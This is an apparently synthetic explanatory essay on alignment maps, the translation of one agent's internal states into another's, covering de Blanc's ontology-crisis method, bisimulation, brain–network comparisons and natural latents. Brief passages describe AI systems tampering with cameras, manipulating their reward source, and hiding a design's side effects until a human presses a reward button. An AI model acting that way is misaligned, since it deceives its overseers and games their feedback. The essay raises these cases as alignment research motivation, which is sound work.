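# Alignment maps: translating one agent's internal states into another's

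## How two agents can represent the same world differently

An alignment map is a function that translates one agent's internal states into another's. We need such a map when two agents observe the same world but summarise it in different terms, as a grandmaster and a chess program do with the same board. "Alignment" here means the correspondence between the two sets of states. In writing on AI, the word more often means that a system pursues the goals its makers intended, and some people who work on that problem hope that alignment maps will help.

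*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) surveys work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning on whether two agents represent the world in the same way. The survey goes back to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could tell that two people experience the same colour differently. Psychologists still ask this kind of question about children and adults, and about speakers of different languages. Watching what two agents do often doesn't answer it. For example, the sorting programs quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list through quite different internal steps.

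### What an agent keeps of what it observes

A woman waiting for a bus is an agent in the sense used in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which is a person or thing that acts towards a goal. Her observations are whatever reaches her senses, such as headlights far down the road or the length of the queue. She cares about where the bus is on its route and how many red lights are ahead of it. This is a hidden state, meaning a condition that the agent does not observe directly but that determines, with some randomness, what she will observe.

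She keeps only a summary of what she sees, something like "about four minutes off, probably crowded", and uses it to decide whether to walk. This summary is her state representation, the internal variables an agent uses to summarise its observations so that it can predict or act. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) illustrates the idea with a self-driving car. A good representation for driving keeps the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the pedestrians, and drops the colour of the buildings and the species of the roadside trees. A machine that surveyed street trees would need to keep the species and could drop most of the traffic details.

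Whether a summary is good therefore depends on its purpose. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026), a theoretical preprint that proposes the term "alignment map", includes this dependence in its definition of a state representation, which must preserve approximately enough information to predict, evaluate or act with respect to some target. So two agents with different targets can receive identical observations, reason without error, and still end up with different states.

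Suppose the woman explains a week of late buses by roadworks on a bridge she never crosses. The roadworks are a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model includes to explain observations. A hidden state is also a latent variable, usually one that changes from moment to moment. The buses, stops, traffic and roadworks in her model make up her ontology, the set of objects and variables a model uses to describe the world. People looking at the same thing can have quite different ontologies. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) gives the example of an alchemist and a chemist.

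The woman's phone may also predict the bus, using a neural network. The network turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, such as (0.2, −1.3, 0.7), though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. The individual entries need not correspond to anything people have a name for. Confusingly, engineers also use "hidden state" for the running list of numbers that some networks carry from one input to the next as a memory. In the terms above, that list is a state representation, because it is inside the agent and summarises the inputs so far.

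### Where two representations come apart

The simplest difference is in the number of states. De Blanc imagines an agent in a corridor that can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its first model has four locations, but the corridor has five. Starting from the left end, both models give the same predictions for two steps to the right. At the third step, the four-location model predicts the right end, while the five-location model predicts more featureless corridor. Once the agent switches to the five-location model, its old and new states cannot be matched one to one. The ends pair off naturally, but the three middle locations in the new model have to share the two in the old one.

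Two agents can also choose different variables. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (Mastrogiovanni, 2026) describes two robots that expect the same event, one holding an estimate of distance and speed and the other an estimate of the time remaining. In a bus-stop version of this example, the woman judges that the bus is 2 km away and covering half a kilometre a minute, while her phone holds only the number 4, for four minutes. Dividing her distance by her speed gives the phone's number, but her two numbers can't be recovered from it, because a bus 4 km away that covers a kilometre a minute also gives 4. The two states can also look inconsistent if they were formed at different times. If the woman makes her estimate at 8:00 and the phone updates to 3 at 8:01, the remaining times differ, but adding each to its own clock reading gives 8:04.

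A third source of mismatch is how finely each agent divides up the world, a difference familiar from human languages. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that grows only through long shared experience and can have some hate in it. The English word "affection" covers *jeong* and much else. Similarly, one passenger might distinguish four places where a bus could be, the Depot, the Bridge, the Market and the Corner, while another distinguishes only "far" (Depot or Bridge) and "near" (Market or Corner). Translating the first passenger's states into the second's is trivial, but translating "far" or "near" back requires guessing between two places.

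Finally, the agents' models may differ in format. De Blanc's agent stores its model as tables. For the four-location corridor, it has a four-by-four table of transition probabilities for each of the two actions, and a three-by-four table giving the probability of each of the three sights in each of the four locations. Each location is only a row or column label, so swapping the labels throughout doesn't change the model. Echchahed and Castro contrast this kind of lookup table, which becomes unwieldy when states are very numerous or continuous, with the vectors that neural networks use. A well-made vector representation places situations near each other when they call for similar behaviour. A map from a table to a vector space therefore has to supply distances that the table doesn't contain.

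Real pairs of agents usually differ in several of these ways at once.

### Who needs a translation

In one setting, which de Blanc studies, an agent replaces its model of the world, so the two "agents" are the same agent before and after the change. His other example is a machine that starts with classical physics, in which temperature comes from the motion of atoms, and then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The machine needs a translation so that whatever its designers specified in the old terms, including its goals, still refers to something.

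The two agents can also be a person and an AI. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a model trained to predict what cameras will show. Someone uses the model to search for actions that lead to good-looking footage, and some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. The model's internal states may well represent the tampering even though the footage doesn't show it. Translating those states into human terms would let people find out about it. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

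Researchers disagree about how different human and machine ontologies are. Hewitt and colleagues assume that they differ at many levels, and expect that even concepts that look shared, such as "sentiment" or "high-quality code", would diverge on inspection. They also consider the opposing view, that larger models trained on more data will converge on human concepts by themselves. They reply that systems better than people at a task are likely to widen the gap, because by definition people do not yet know how to do what such systems do. Chess provides some support for this. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers extracted concepts new to human players from the internal representations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, and taught them to four grandmasters.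 So at least some machine concepts were new to experts, and at least some of those are learnable. The study provides little evidence about concepts that the extraction method missed.

In the remaining setting, both agents are neural networks that were trained separately. Sucholutsky and colleagues report that a different random starting point can be enough to produce different internal representations, but also that networks tend to end up highly similar unless someone deliberately encourages diversity. Both findings can hold because the distances between inputs can be the same in two networks even when their coordinates are unrelated. Engineers want a translation so that they can combine networks that were expensive to train without retraining them. In one case the survey describes, researchers used little more than linear regression to map an image network's embeddings into a text network's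 space.

### The mathematics, with small numbers

Most of the examples use the two passengers, with their four places and two words. Suppose the bus is equally likely to be at any of the four places.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. If the second passenger says "near", the probability that the bus is at the Corner is 1/2, but if the bus is at the Corner, the probability that she says "near" is 1. An alignment map can return conditional probabilities, so a reasonable translation of "near" into the first passenger's terms is "Market 1/2, Corner 1/2".

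Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity $X$ whose values have probabilities $p(x)$, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in units of bits. Four equally likely places give 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the bus. If the bus spent 97% of its time at the Corner and 1% at each of the other places, the entropy would fall to about 0.24 bits.

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. It equals $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. The four equally likely places have an entropy of 2 bits. Hearing "near" or "far" leaves two equally likely places, or 1 bit, so the word and the place share 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the second passenger had chosen her word by tossing a coin, the word and the place would share 0 bits.

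The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities, $Q$, stands in for another, $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose the bus is late on half of all days and a forecast puts the chance at one quarter. The divergence of the truth from the forecast is about 0.21 bits, while the divergence of the forecast from the truth is about 0.19 bits, so the order matters. If the forecast instead rules out lateness altogether, the first divergence is infinite and the second is exactly 1 bit.

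The last two tools, linear maps and rotations, apply to vectors. A linear map produces each output number as a weighted sum of the input numbers. For example, the rule $(x, y) \to (2x + y,\ 3y)$ is linear and sends (3, 1) to (7, 3). Some linear maps lose information, such as $(x, y) \to x + y$, which sends both (3, 1) and (1, 3) to 4. Dividing distance by speed is not linear, because doubling both inputs leaves the answer unchanged instead of doubling it. A rotation is a linear map that turns the space about the origin and keeps every distance and angle. A quarter turn sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, so (3, 1) goes to (−1, 3), which is just as far from the origin.

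### A similarity score is not a map

Much of the research on comparing representations measures how alike two systems' representations are and reports a single number. Sucholutsky and colleagues distinguish this aim from two others: bridging the representations by finding a correspondence or a shared space, and making them more alike by changing one of the systems. An alignment map is a way of bridging them.

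A small case shows how much the number leaves out. Three networks, A, B and C, process the same three images. Network A embeds them at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), network B at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 0), and network C at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0). A widely used method, representational similarity analysis, lists the distances between each network's responses and then correlates the lists. Within every one of these networks the distances are 3, 4 and 5, so A matches B perfectly and matches C perfectly too. Now A receives a fourth image and embeds it at (1, 1). If the pattern continues, the corresponding state in B is (−1, 1), because a quarter turn carries A's states into B's. In C it is (1, 1), because there the map is a mirror reflection. Someone who kept the three matched pairs of states could work out either map. The score is the same in both cases and gives no way to choose. (Philosophers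 know a more stubborn relative of this problem as the indeterminacy of translation.)

Similarity scores can also be misleadingly low. The survey describes two hypothetical systems that carry the same two signals. One devotes 99% of its neurons to the first signal and 1% to the second, and the other does the reverse. Representational similarity analysis rates them as very dissimilar because most of their activity represents different signals. Regression, which fits a linear map from one system to the other and scores how well the map predicts, rates them as identical. The regression result is more useful for translation here, because everything in the first system's state can be recovered from the second's. Regression also produces a map that can be applied to states produced after the fitting.

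## What a translation has to preserve

Regression will fit some map between any two sets of states, even when the two agents have nothing in common, so we need to say what a map must preserve before we call it a translation.

### The definition and three tests

Write $Z_A$ for the set of states the sender can be in and $Z_B$ for the receiver's. An alignment map $f$ assigns to each state in $Z_A$ a probability distribution over $Z_B$, which may put all its weight on a single state. With finitely many states, $f$ is a table with one column for each sender state, and every column sums to 1. For the two passengers at the bus stop, the maps in the two directions are

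$$f=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\1/2&0\\0&1/2\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $f$ stand for the Depot, the Bridge, the Market and the Corner, and its rows stand for "far" and "near". The map $g$ goes from the words back to the places.

This definition is so permissive that a table sending all four places to "near" is also an alignment map, and so is a table of random columns. To tell good maps from bad ones, suppose that the bus runs in a loop, moving to the next place each minute, from the Depot to the Bridge, the Market, the Corner and back to the Depot, and that the passengers can see it only at the Corner.

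The observation test requires the two agents to predict the same sights. Let the table $O_A$ give the probability of each sight in each of the sender's states, and let $O_B$ do the same for the receiver. The test is then $O_B f = O_A$. The passengers' map fails because the first passenger is certain to see the bus when it is at the Corner, but the translation "near" gives that sight a probability of only 1/2.

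A map can pass the observation test and still be wrong. Suppose both passengers distinguish all four places, and someone who translates between them mixes up the Depot and the Bridge. The translation still matches what the passengers see, because the bus is out of view at both places. But a passenger who hears "Depot" when the bus is at the Bridge will expect the bus a minute later than it comes.

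The commuting test catches this mistake. It compares two routes: translate the state and let the receiver's model predict the next minute, or let the sender's model predict the next minute and translate the result. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the tables of transition probabilities, the routes agree when $T_B f = f T_A$. With the mix-up, the first route takes the Bridge to "Depot" and then to "Bridge", while the second takes it to the Market and then to "Market". When a map passes both the observation test and the commuting test, the predicted sights agree at every later time too, because

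$$O_B T_B^n f = O_B f\, T_A^n = O_A T_A^n.$$

On its own, though, the commuting test is easy to pass. If the receiver has only one state, "somewhere", both routes always end there.

To pass the ranking test, a map must preserve preferences. If the sender prefers $z$ to $z'$, the receiver should value $f(z)$ above $f(z')$. Whether a map passes depends on the goal. The bus takes three minutes to reach the Corner from the Depot and two from the Bridge, so a passenger who needs three minutes to buy coffee hopes the bus is at the Depot. Both places translate as "far", so the translation loses her preference. For a passenger who only needs two minutes, "far" and "near" are enough. This test can be much looser than the commuting test, and *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) reviews several methods that use this freedom to keep only the aspects of the dynamics that a particular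 objective requires. A stricter test would require the map to preserve the effects of interventions, in which someone sets a variable by hand.

### Simulating in one direction or in both

Much of the theory of such maps concerns Markov decision processes, which are models with actions and rewards. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward and moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. A homomorphism is a one-way map from a detailed process of this kind onto a coarser one. It consists of a function $f$ that merges states and a rule $g_s$ that translates the actions available in each state. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), a paper on planning at several levels of detail, gives the condition as

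$$\bar T\big(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)\big)=\sum_{s''\in[s']}T(s''\mid s,a),$$

where $[s']$ contains every detailed state that $f$ merges with $s'$. Rewards have to match as well. This is the commuting test with actions added: the left side translates and then predicts, and the right side predicts and then translates by adding up.

"Far" and "near" cannot satisfy this condition with any choice of numbers in the coarser model. The probability of moving into "near" is 0 from the Depot and 1 from the Bridge, but the coarser model has only one probability for both stops. Merging the Depot with the Market, and the Bridge with the Corner, does satisfy the condition, because the bus alternates between the two pairs. The resulting two-state model reproduces the movement between pairs exactly, but it is of little use to someone waiting for a bus.

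In the version of bisimulation de Blanc uses, each model can simulate the other, with one map to carry states across and another to carry them back. The two-state miniature doesn't meet this condition, because knowing which pair of places the bus is in doesn't determine which of the two it is at. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) traces bisimulation to Milner and Park, who introduced it around 1980 for systems without probabilities, and to Larsen and Skou, who extended it to probabilistic ones. Within a single decision process, two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states.

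Both notions, in their exact form, fail when states differ even slightly. If a bus breaks down with probability 0.1 on one route and 0.1001 on another, the routes are not bisimilar, though passengers would not notice the difference. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) reports the criticism that exact bisimulation is too strict and should be replaced by a graded measure. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns and Panangaden, 2012) defines such a measure, a distance between states that is zero when they are bisimilar and otherwise grows with the differences in their rewards and in where their actions lead. The paper also uses this distance to bound the error in the best achievable reward that results from merging states that are close but not bisimilar.

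A translation also doesn't always need to be exact for its purpose. *Realizable Abstractions* proves that every homomorphism yields a coarse model whose plans can be carried out in the detailed model. It also proves that some coarse models have this property even though no homomorphism produces them.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc wants a map that carries an agent's goal from its old model of the world, $O_0$, to its new model, $O_1$. He uses finite state models, stored as the tables described earlier: a transition table $T^x$ for each action $x$, and a sensor table $A$ for what the agent sees in each hidden state.

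The goal is a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each state of the old model. The map $\phi$ runs from new states to old ones because the agent now represents the world in new states and has to evaluate them using $U$. It uses $\phi$ to translate a new state into an old one, then takes the old state's utility. The translated goal is therefore $U\circ\phi$, which applies $\phi$ first and then $U$.

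De Blanc asks that $\phi$ depend only on the structure of the two models and ignore how anyone has labelled the states. If the models are the same up to relabelling, $\phi$ should be that relabelling, and if they are nearly the same it should be nearly a relabelling. To get this he introduces a second map from old states to new ones. He writes it $\phi^{-1}$, though it need not be a true inverse, and he chooses the pair to minimise

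$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big).$$

Here $D$ adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the columns, with the model's own table as the truth and the translated one as the approximation. (In the formula that de Blanc prints, the sensor terms multiply tables whose sizes don't fit. The terms above follow his description in words.)

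The term $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ is the result of translating a new state into old terms, predicting the effect of action $x$ in the old model, and translating that prediction back. De Blanc's criterion is therefore stricter than the commuting test, since a map that commutes perfectly will still score badly if translating a state into old terms and back yields a different state.

### The corridor

His test case is the corridor that the agent believed had four locations but that has five. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. He used hill-climbing, which starts from random tables and repeatedly makes small changes that improve the score. The table below gives the best of ten runs, with the locations in each model numbered from the left. Where a location splits, the probabilities are in brackets.

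| Starting location | New model to old ($\phi$) | Old model to new ($\phi^{-1}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 (0.715), 3 (0.270), 1 (0.014) |
| 3 | 2 (0.503), 3 (0.496) | 4 (0.715), 3 (0.283), 1 (0.001) |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | no such location |

$\phi$ maps the new end locations to the old ends, and the new second and fourth locations to the old second and third. It splits the new middle location about evenly between the old second and third.

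The old utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Composing them with $\phi$ gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still wants to stand only at the right end. De Blanc considers this the intuitive answer, which seems right. But this goal was easy to carry over because it concerned a place that both models have and that the agent can recognise by sight. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second location, the same $\phi$ would give the new second location a utility of 1 and the middle location 0.503. It isn't obvious that anyone who chose the old goal would have wanted the middle location to get about half the utility.

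The translation preserves the dynamics less well. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the five locations and steps right, to the fourth. To predict this through the old model, we first translate the agent's position with $\phi$, which gives the old second and third locations a probability of about one half each. The step moves these probabilities to the old third and fourth locations. Translating back gives the correct location, the fourth, a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, but gives the fifth about 0.50, so the wrong location comes out as the most likely.

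A new state can also get lost when it is mapped to the old ontology and back with no step in between. The middle location returns as itself with probability only 0.276, and as its left or right neighbour with probabilities 0.360 and 0.355. Each of those neighbours returns as itself with probability 0.715, and the ends always do. When the old states are mapped to the new ontology and back, the two inner locations return as themselves with probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.86. (De Blanc's table also gives a probability of 0.137 that the old third location returns as the left end. This must be a misprint, since its column would then sum to 1.136, and recomputing the entry gives 0.001.) De Blanc concludes that the agent can nearly recover its initial information after mapping from one ontology to the other, which is fair for the old states but overstates how well the new middle location is recovered.

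No choice of maps could have avoided this entirely. The five survival probabilities add up to the trace of $\phi^{-1}\phi$ (the sum of its diagonal entries), which always equals the trace of $\phi\phi^{-1}$. Since $\phi\phi^{-1}$ is a four-by-four table of probabilities, its trace is at most 4. When five locations are mapped to four and back, their average survival probability is therefore at most 0.8. De Blanc's maps achieve about 0.74.

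They do not reach 0.8 because the divergence rules out the mapping that would achieve it, which sends the old second and third locations straight to the new second and fourth and gives the middle location no weight. In the new model, a step right from the second location always leads to the middle. A translated prediction that gives the middle a probability of zero therefore incurs an infinite penalty, so the search has to move some weight there from the neighbours.

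Nearly all of the mismatch between the two models is in their transitions. The total score, recomputed from the printed tables, is about 9.9 bits, while two identical models would score 0. About 7.6 bits come from using the old model to predict the new one's transitions, and about 2.3 from the reverse. The sensor terms contribute less than 0.05 bits.

### From classical to quantum physics

De Blanc doesn't try his method on his other example, the machine that switches from classical to quantum physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The method would fail there at the first step because it only works if both models have finitely many states.

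Even a single qubit, the smallest quantum memory, breaks this condition. An ordinary bit has two definite states, 0 and 1, whereas a qubit has a continuum of them, which physicists picture as the surface of a ball. *Is the quantum state real?* (2014) recounts a theorem by Hardy that no model with a finite number of underlying classical states can reproduce the quantum predictions for even one qubit. Rounding the continuum off to a large finite table would only approximate those predictions, and de Blanc describes his method as computationally intractable for large ontologies.

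The difficulty comes from the table format, and other kinds of map do better. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained ordinary neural networks to predict the next symbol in sequences that a single qubit can generate and no finite classical model can. As each network read a sequence, one fixed linear map plus a constant shift converted its internal activity into the changing state of the qubit. Networks with random weights fitted poorly, so the match came from training. This is a simple alignment map between an ordinary network and a quantum model, but de Blanc's search could never have found it.

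Physicists also have their own commuting test for the step from classical to quantum mechanics. The classical state of a set of particles consists of their positions and momenta. A procedure called quantisation takes a quantity $a$ that depends on positions and momenta and returns an operator $\mathrm{Op}(a)$, the quantum counterpart of that quantity. Egorov's theorem, of which Prouff (2024), in *Egorov's theorem in the Weyl–Hörmander calculus*, proves a general version, states that

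$$e^{itP}\,\mathrm{Op}(a)\,e^{-itP}\approx\mathrm{Op}(a\circ F_t).$$

On the left, we quantise first and then evolve the system quantum mechanically for a time $t$, where $P$ is the energy operator. On the right, we evolve the system classically for the same time, using $F_t$ to carry each classical state forward, and then quantise. The two sides agree exactly for a harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on an ideal spring. In most other cases they agree only approximately, and only up to the Ehrenfest time. This time is shorter when the classical motion is more unstable, and it grows only logarithmically as the system becomes more nearly classical.

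Quantisation gives the machine's goal a definite meaning in the new model, because temperature depends on the energy of the atoms' motion, which is a function of their momenta. The goal keeps that meaning after the Ehrenfest time, but the machine is no longer justified in using classical forecasts to plan how to reach it. A gas of colliding atoms is unstable in the relevant sense, so detailed classical forecasts of it are reliable only for a short time.

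Quantisation still assumes that both theories describe the same particles. De Blanc worried that a quantum ontology may not include atoms at all, in which case Egorov's theorem can't be applied.

### What the method leaves undecided

Some objections to de Blanc's method are technical, and he raises several himself. Hill-climbing can stop at a local optimum, a pair of tables that no small change improves although a better pair exists elsewhere, and de Blanc's program found several. His published pair is not quite a local optimum. It maps the old second location to the left end with probability 0.014, and moving that probability to the new second location lowers the total in the formula above by about 0.1 bits. An error this small does no harm in a corridor. But in a large model, where nobody can check the answer against intuition, an agent could adopt a poor translation of its goal without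 any sign that a better one existed.

The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. The sensor terms compare $A_0\phi$ with $A_1$ row by row, so both tables need the same list of sights. This limits the method's use for translating between different agents, such as a person and a robot. Related work removes part of this restriction. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that distances based on homomorphisms can match different sets of actions, unlike distances based on bisimulation, which need the same actions in both models. A robot's "apply torque" could then correspond to a person's "push". De Blanc lists matching different senses as an open problem, along with continuous models and time steps of different lengths.

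In a forum discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter complains that he never explains why he chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. The choice matters because the divergence's infinite penalties forced the corridor maps to spread probability over several states. Another commenter thinks choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms is at best highly premature.

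That second complaint has some force when the new model draws a distinction that the old one didn't. Suppose the passenger who knows only "far" and "near" likes the bus to be near, and then learns that "near" covers two places. $U\circ\phi$ values the Market and the Corner equally. She might too, or she might have wanted "near" because it meant she could see the bus, in which case only the Corner will do. Her old model can't settle which is true, and neither can any measure of structural similarity. The same problem arises in the classical-to-quantum case wherever quantum physics distinguishes situations that classical physics treats as the same.

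### Goals about percepts and goals about the world

One way to avoid translation is to define the agent's goal over percepts, its raw inputs. An agent can replace its whole model of the world and still receive the same kinds of input, so a goal about inputs never needs translating. De Blanc's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, which always tries to maximise the numbers it receives through its reward channel.

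De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about how it changes its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent that cares only about the signal may manipulate whatever produces it. Likewise, a passenger whose goal was for her phone to display "0 minutes" could achieve it by breaking the phone.

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values are functions of latent variables in their own models of the world. We care about trees, cars and other people, which we infer from our senses, and we care about their actual condition, not our estimate of it. For example, someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, even though they may never find out.

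This makes it hard to say what a helpful AI should aim for. Wentworth describes an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but they don't notice a massacre that the pictures leave out. The AI could conclude that people mainly want massacres to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee the consequences and their model of the world may be unable to represent some of the actions.

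He models a person as an ideal reasoner who has a causal model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. That utility depends on variables in the model, most of them latent. An AI that adopts the person's model inherits its errors and predicts badly, but a better model may have no variables that correspond to what the person values. The pointers problem is to define what it means for a person's latent variables to correspond to things in the world or in another agent's model, and to determine which things, if any, they correspond to.

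The phrase "if there are any" matters for alignment maps because a concept in the old model may have no counterpart in the new one. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Every column of de Blanc's $\phi$ has to sum to 1, so if the old model contains only happy ghosts and unhappy ghosts, each new state has to translate into some mixture of the two. The table can't represent the absence of ghosts. Replying to a commenter who doubted that any general way of matching models exists, Wentworth suggests that one probably does if it is allowed to return an error when a concept has no counterpart. An error would at least avoid a misleading translation, but somebody would still have to decide what the person's values now recommend. The commenter thinks this should depend on how the person would endorse resolving it, and that outsiders shouldn't impose a general rule.

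Another commenter argues that the problem may solve itself, because a very capable AI will understand what people mean by their words. Wentworth replies that understanding isn't enough. He imagines an AI trained to maximise how often he presses a button, which he promises to press in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pressed the button. To prevent this, its designers need to know which of its internal variables represent what he wants, or have some other way of pointing to them, so that they can train it on those variables. This requires an alignment map that stays accurate under the pressure of that training.

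### The commuting test on brains and networks

De Blanc could write out his transition tables by hand, but nobody can do that for a brain or a large network, so researchers who compare them have mostly relied on similarity scores. These scores may not distinguish well between different systems. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) applied a standard set of comparisons to a broad range of vision models, using brain scans of people watching videos, and found that quite different models looked equally brain-like.

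Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, measures failures of the commuting test instead. His "naturality violation score" takes its name from category theory, a branch of mathematics in which a map is natural if the two routes agree. The steps that he compares are changes from one image to another, such as replacing a picture of a chair with a picture of a dog. He describes each change as a difference $\Delta$ between the two images' embeddings in a third system, separate from both the brain and the network under study. A linear map $\Phi_B$, fitted to data, predicts how the brain's response shifts with $\Delta$, and another, $\Phi_M$, predicts how the network's response shifts. A translator $\eta$ carries brain responses to network responses. The routes agree when $\eta(\Phi_B(\Delta))=\Phi_M(\Delta)$, and the score for this direction is

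$$\frac{\text{average of } \|\eta(\Phi_B(\Delta))-\Phi_M(\Delta)\|}{\text{the same average after shuffling the pairs of images}}.$$

Kamitani averages this with the equivalent score for translation from network to brain. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means agreement no better than in the shuffled data. He fitted the translators in the usual way, on responses to single images, and did not train them to commute.

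He first tested the score on artificial data with five independent factors: two for position, and one each for size, angle and colour. A simulated brain represented all five. One simulated network kept only the two position factors, and another kept only the other three. Both networks scored 0.99 on canonical correlation, a common similarity measure. The violation score for single factors was about 0.02 for those a network had kept and 0.57 for those it had dropped, so he could use it to see which changes survived translation as well as how many.

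The real data came from five people who viewed photographs of objects in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Kamitani fitted the maps on 1,200 images and tested them on all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 other images. He compared five visual regions of the brain with eight layers in each of three image-recognition networks, and used three embedding systems to define the changes. Of the six kinds of change in his main analysis, those between animate and inanimate things translated best, with an average score of 0.39, where lower is better. Texture was next at 0.52, and the real-world size of the object was worst at 0.72. Changes in brightness and fine detail translated best between early visual regions and shallow layers, while changes in animacy and size translated best between higher regions and deeper layers. Kamitani settled his analysis on one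 person's data, then ran it on the other four and found the same pattern.

Animacy's lead is less secure than it appears from the averages. Two of the three embedding systems fail Kamitani's check for some kinds of change because they don't encode the property well enough to define the change. He flags these cases but includes them in the averages, which raises the scores of the other properties. The one system that passes for all six kinds of change gives 0.37 for animacy and 0.40 for texture, and that gap is smaller than the variation between people. The split between early and higher visual regions still appears within that system.

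The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. In the artificial test, a network that retained none of the factors scored about 0.58, well below the 1.0 that is supposed to represent chance, so a score of 0.72 or even 0.5 on brain data doesn't by itself establish much shared structure. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of embedding system. When there is no third system and the direction of each change is estimated separately in the brain and in the network, the score for animacy rises to 0.83. Kamitani takes this to show that the comparison needs a common reference for what counts as the same change. He also notes that all the brain data come from a single set of recordings, and that a sharper test would record people's brain activity while changing what they see in controlled ways.

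## When a translation is guaranteed to exist

De Blanc searches for a map between two models, and Kamitani scores maps he has already fitted, but neither method shows beforehand whether a good map exists. Wentworth and Lorell address this question in *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine an agent who wants her latent variable to be recoverable from the latent of any other agent who predicts the same observations, whatever that agent's model contains. This requirement seems demanding because, as Quine argued, models with identical predictions can have very different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some latents meet it and identify which ones.

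### What Alice and Bob have to share

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Each model covers some observables $X$ and the agent's own latent variable, $\Lambda^A$ or $\Lambda^B$. For example, suppose two bus stops, the Market and the Corner, each have a screen and a camera. Both screens show whether the bus line is running late today, and each camera shows whether anyone is queueing at its stop. Let $Z$ represent the lateness, $A$ the Market queue and $B$ the Corner queue, where all three are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The Market then provides $X_1=(Z,A)$ and the Corner provides $X_2=(Z,B)$.

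The first premise is that both agents assign the same probabilities to the observables. Here they both assign 1/8 to each of the eight combinations of lateness and queues, and both rule out the two screens disagreeing. They can differ about everything else, because $X$ doesn't have to include all they observe.

They also have to divide $X$ into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts that are separated in space or time, like the two stops, but the proof doesn't require this.

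The last premise is mediation. Each agent's latent has to make the parts independent in that agent's own model:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

So once Alice knows the value of her latent, she learns nothing more about the Corner by looking at the Market. $Z$ mediates, and so does the pair $(Z,A)$. An empty latent does not mediate, because a late notice at the Market makes a late notice at the Corner certain. Adding information can also break mediation. If a latent records both $Z$ and whether the two queues match, then when Alice sees a queue at the Market, she knows whether there is one at the Corner.

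Mediation doesn't require Bob to posit a hidden cause. If he simply predicts the Corner from what he sees at the Market, we can treat $X_1$ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once he knows $X_1$, he can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$.

### Natural latents and the proof

A latent is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. $Z$ is redundant because anyone can read it off either screen, but $A$ isn't, because only the Market camera shows it. A latent is natural if it is both redundant and a mediator.

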